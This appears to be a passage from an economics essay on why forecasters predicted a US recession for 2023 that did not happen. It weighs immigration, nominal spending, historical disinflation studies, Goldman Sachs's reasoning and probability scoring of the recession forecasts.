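In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for Congress, expected net immigration of 1.0 million people in 2023. It later estimated 3.3 million, according to *New immigration estimates help make sense of the pace of employment* (Edelberg and Watson, 2024). The Dallas Fed reports that a household survey suggests a smaller inflow of 2.5 million.

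Estimates of immigration's effect on growth vary widely. Axios' *How immigration is driving U.S. job growth* (2024) cites Edelberg and Watson's finding that the increase in immigration directly added 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth from 2022. They also estimated that immigration added about 0.2 points to consumer spending growth in 2023. The Dallas Fed's *Declining immigration weighs on GDP growth, with little impact on inflation* (2025) suggests a much larger effect. It estimates that the later fall in immigration lowered 2025 growth by 0.75 to 1 percentage point, compared with a scenario in which immigration followed the CBO's projections.

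The CBO estimates that 2.3 million more people arrived in 2023 than it had projected in 2019, or about 0.7% of the population. The household survey implies 1.5 million more, or about 0.4%. If output rose in proportion to population, immigration would have added between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points to growth. The true effect in 2023 was probably smaller, because people arrived throughout the year and many asylum seekers had to wait for permission to work. Immigration therefore explains some of the two-point gap, but most of it must have other causes.

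Immigrants may also have made it easier to bring inflation down. Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in 2024, argues that wages would have risen faster without them, making disinflation more painful. The Dallas Fed is more cautious because immigrants also buy goods and rent homes, and this demand can offset most of the effect on inflation.

### Spending in dollars

Sumner's other explanation is that the Fed slowed nominal GDP, the dollar value of everything the economy produces, only gradually. Nominal GDP growth is roughly real growth plus inflation. If nominal GDP grows by 6% a year and inflation drops from 6% to 3%, real growth rises from zero to 3%. Employers whose dollar revenues keep growing can also afford the wages they agreed to pay. Sumner points out that wage growth slowed much less than inflation, and in this view only a sharp slowdown in wage growth causes high unemployment.

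This explanation is also commentary, and its first part is mostly arithmetic. Strong nominal spending and falling inflation in 2023 had to mean real growth. The other causes are needed to explain why people kept spending and why companies raised prices more slowly.

### Why forecasters expected a recession

Forecasters knew that inflation was high and the Fed was raising rates fast, and that this combination had usually been followed by a recession. In April 2022 Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, said that whenever US inflation had been above 4% and unemployment below 5%, a recession had followed within two years. He put the odds of a recession at "certainly better than half, and quite possibly two thirds or more", Fortune (2022) reported.

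*A labor market view on the risks of a U.S. hard landing* (Domash and Summers, 2022) bases a similar warning on annual wage growth of 6.5%. A summary on Summers's website, *Fed Soft Landing/Recession*, uses different thresholds: wage growth above 5% and unemployment below 4%. Such rules are weaker evidence than they seem, because with only a handful of past recessions to fit, it is easy to find thresholds that would have signaled every one. No recession came within two years of the April warning.

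Cecchetti, Feroli and colleagues (2023) made the most careful version of the historical argument in *Managing Disinflations*. They smoothed inflation over nine quarters and found 17 falls of about two percentage points or more in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom since 1950. They concluded that central banks had contributed to 16 of these, and all 16 came with a recession. In the United States, each point of disinflation had typically come with an extra 1.5 points of unemployment, so lowering inflation by more than two points could push unemployment above 6.5%. By June 2024, unemployment had reached only 4.1%.

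### How many past cases were there?

The 16 disinflations provide far fewer than 16 independent cases because most began around the same time as others. Four began in the mid-1970s, four in the early 1980s, four between 1989 and 1992, and two in 2007. Only the American disinflations of 1957 and 1969 began separately from the rest. That leaves six separate episodes, and in several of them an oil shock or a financial crisis also hurt the economy. If each episode had only a 70% chance of bringing a recession, all six would still bring one about one time in eight.

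Cecchetti and colleagues excluded the disinflation of 1951, which some observers thought the closest parallel to 2022, because the Fed had tightened only after most of the fall in inflation. The 1951 disinflation was among those that raised unemployment least, although it too was associated with a recession. They also excluded two tightenings without recessions, in the mid-1980s and mid-1990s, because the Fed had acted before inflation rose much. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave out the most encouraging cases. The remaining cases were still somewhat encouraging, because disinflation had raised unemployment less when inflation started high and fell quickly, as it did after 2022.

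The record looks better when judged by what happens after a central bank raises rates. Blinder (2023) examined eleven US tightenings since 1965. According to Conversable Economist (2023), three were not followed by a recession, and two of the eight recessions that did follow had other causes, one of them the pandemic. The columnist McGeever describes a study of 70 tightenings in 25 economies by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The study defined a hard landing as two consecutive quarters of negative growth within three years of the interest-rate peak.

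| Study | Cases | Cases followed by a recession | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecchetti and colleagues | 16 disinflations in four countries | 16 | 100% |
| Blinder | 11 US tightenings | 8 | 73% |
| BIS | 70 tightenings in 25 economies | 41 | 59% |

Brookings reports that Blinder calls five of the eleven landings soft or "softish" because his definition allows a fall in GDP of less than 1%. The number of soft landings therefore depends on the definition as well as on the cases, and it was not obvious in 2022 which cases to use. In November 2022 nobody knew that inflation would fall, so forecasters could see the tightening but could only hope for disinflation. In February 2023, after reviewing Blinder's mixed record, Conversable Economist still expected a recession.

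The Fed's staff, who were better informed than outside forecasters, were also worried about a recession. In November 2022 they considered a mild recession about as likely as their main forecast of sluggish growth. After several banks failed in the spring of 2023, they made a mild recession their main forecast.

### The case for lower odds

On 18 November, a few days after the SPF's results came out, Hatzius, Phillips and Mericle (2022) explained why Goldman Sachs expected no recession. They measured how overheated the labour market was by adding job openings to employment and subtracting the number of people in the labour force. This gap had peaked at 5.9 million, and they thought it had to shrink to about 2 million before wage growth could slow enough.

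By November the gap had narrowed to just over 4 million, entirely because companies were advertising fewer jobs, without reducing employment. Hatzius and colleagues expected this to continue. They also thought that most of the drag from expiring pandemic aid was over, that real household income would grow by 3.5% in 2023, and that recovering supply chains would push goods prices down. Goldman Sachs (2022) added that people still expected low inflation in the long run, unlike in the 1970s.

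This argument had no good precedent either, because job openings had never fallen so far outside a recession. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz note that large declines had historically come with much higher unemployment. Goldman's economists were betting that the pandemic had changed this relationship. They turned out to be right, and Furman observed in 2023 that the labour market was cooling through fewer openings, without much higher unemployment.

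Goldman's central forecast was surprisingly similar to the SPF panel's. Goldman predicted growth of 1.1% over the four quarters of 2023, and the panel's medians implied 0.8%. Both were much too low. Goldman expected unemployment to rise by half a point to about 4.2%, and the panel's median for the end of the year was 4.4%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022). They disagreed more about how likely such a slow economy was to enter a downturn.

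Goldman's 35% estimate of recession risk was not a confident prediction of growth. In a January 2023 discussion published by Goldman Sachs (2023), Hatzius said, "That's not a low number." That month, another group at the bank put the chance of a recession at 45 to 55%, according to Axios' *Goldman's outlook for 2023 is "foggy"* (2023).

Thornberg (2023) of the consultancy Beacon Economics went much further and put the odds at 5%. He argued that recessions happen when an imbalance such as a housing bubble collapses, and that 2022 had no such imbalance. He therefore found rate rises aimed at inflation less alarming than those aimed at a bubble. The distinction is plausible for 2001 and 2007, but it fits poorly with the early 1980s, when the Fed's fight against inflation was a major cause of recession.

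### The missed inflation and the pull of the crowd

Forecasters had recently underestimated inflation badly. Romer and Romer report that from early 2020 to mid-2022, the SPF panel never predicted that inflation a year ahead would be above 2.6% on the Fed's preferred measure, but inflation went on to exceed 7%. Throughout 2021 and early 2022, the panel repeatedly expected inflation to fall quickly with little rise in unemployment. That roughly happened later, but by then many forecasters had stopped expecting it.

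In November 2022 the panel's median inflation forecast for the four quarters of 2023 was 2.9%, almost exactly right, which suggests that the forecasters had not become too pessimistic about inflation itself. They did overestimate how much lowering inflation would hurt the economy. Their earlier mistake may have contributed by making a painless recovery seem naive, but higher interest rates were also a good reason to expect more harm. The survey data don't show how much each factor contributed.

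Summers and others who had correctly warned about inflation went on to predict a recession, and their earlier success may also have led some forecasters to trust them. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). Thornberg argues that forecasters get caught up in shared stories like everyone else. He notes that the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel put the odds of a recession at only about 25% in the first half of 2007, shortly before a real one, and at about 60% in the first half of 2023.

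Those two numbers show that the panel was wrong twice, but its members could have made the same mistakes without copying one another, because they were looking at the same data. The panel was also deeply divided in January 2023, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to conform. The SPF panelists answered anonymously, so they had even less reason to conform, yet they were nearly as pessimistic about growth. Shared information and a shared reading of history can explain most of the pessimism.

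### Was a near-even chance wrong?

The SPF panel's risks for the four quarters of 2023, 47.2, 49.4, 46.1 and 43.5%, don't reveal how likely the panelists thought it was that the whole year would pass without a decline. If the quarters were independent, the chance was

$$0.528 \times 0.506 \times 0.539 \times 0.565 \approx 0.08.$$

At the other extreme, the risks could move together as closely as possible, so that GDP fell in another quarter only if it also fell in the second, the riskiest one. The chance of a year without a decline would then be

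$$1 - 0.494 = 0.506,$$

or about 51%.

The real figure was probably between these two, because bad quarters tend to cluster without moving in perfect step. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a weak year, in which each quarter had an 80% risk of a decline, and a 50% chance of a normal year, in which each had a 13% risk. The average risk per quarter is then 46.5%, close to the panel's. The chance of no negative quarter is

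$$0.5 \times 0.2^4 + 0.5 \times 0.87^4 \approx 0.29.$$

Under this assumption, the panel gave the actual outcome a 29% chance, so the outcome alone does not show that the forecast was wrong.

A single outcome does say a little about which forecasters to trust. Suppose that in late 2022 someone had been equally inclined to believe Goldman's 35% and the *Wall Street Journal* panel's 63%. Goldman had given the absence of a recession a 65% chance, and the *Journal*'s panel had given it 37%. The belief in Goldman should therefore rise from 50% to

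$$\frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.37} \approx 64\%.$$

That is a modest change. Three separate false alarms at 63% would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of three in a row would be only about 5% if the probabilities were right. But forecasters rarely give a recession probability as high as they did in 2022, so it could take decades to see three such forecasts.

Other parts of the panel's forecast are harder to defend. It gave only a 9.9% chance to annual growth of 2.5% or more, so the strength of the economy was a bigger surprise than the absence of a negative quarter. The 43.5% risk for the last quarter of 2023 is also questionable, because the panel's forecasts four quarters ahead had shown no skill and it had usually put that risk at about 18%. The near-even risk for the first quarter of 2023 was more reasonable, because the panel had a decent record at that horizon and two of the three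 latest GDP growth figures were negative at the time.

### Why higher odds are easier to fault

Past experience gave less reason to expect a recession within 12 months than to expect one eventually. In the BIS study, 59% of tightenings led to a recession within three years of the interest-rate peak. If the risk was the same every year, that is about 25% a year. On the same assumption, Summers's figure of two thirds over two years is about 42% a year. The *Journal*'s panel put the probability for a single year at 63%, higher than either.

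Forecasters could justify raising the probability of a recession from 42% to 63% with new evidence, but only if that evidence was more than twice as likely to appear before a recession year as before any other year. The inverted yield curve was the best candidate for such evidence, but its record was based on the same few recessions as the historical argument, so using both came close to counting the same evidence twice.

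The next table shows each forecast's squared error, which is averaged to give the Brier score. The entry for Goldman's second group uses the midpoint of its range.

| Forecaster | Chance of a recession | Squared error without a recession | Squared error if one had come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Economics | 5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Goldman Sachs, chief economist | 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Goldman Sachs, second group | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
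| *Wall Street Journal* panel, January 2023 | 61% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Bloomberg Economics | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Beacon Economics scores best for 2023, but a forecaster who puts the chance of recession at 5% every year will score best in most years and very badly when a recession comes. The 100% forecast is the only one that a single year can prove wrong, because it ruled out a year without a recession.

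Negative growth forecasts also needed strong evidence, because in the earlier example they make sense only if the chance of a recession is above 60%. The error in a point forecast can also be measured, and the *Journal*'s January forecast for the second quarter of 2023 was almost three points too low. The Livingston panel's June 2023 forecast is the hardest to excuse, because growth had already beaten expectations twice when the panel predicted that the economy would shrink in the second half of the year.
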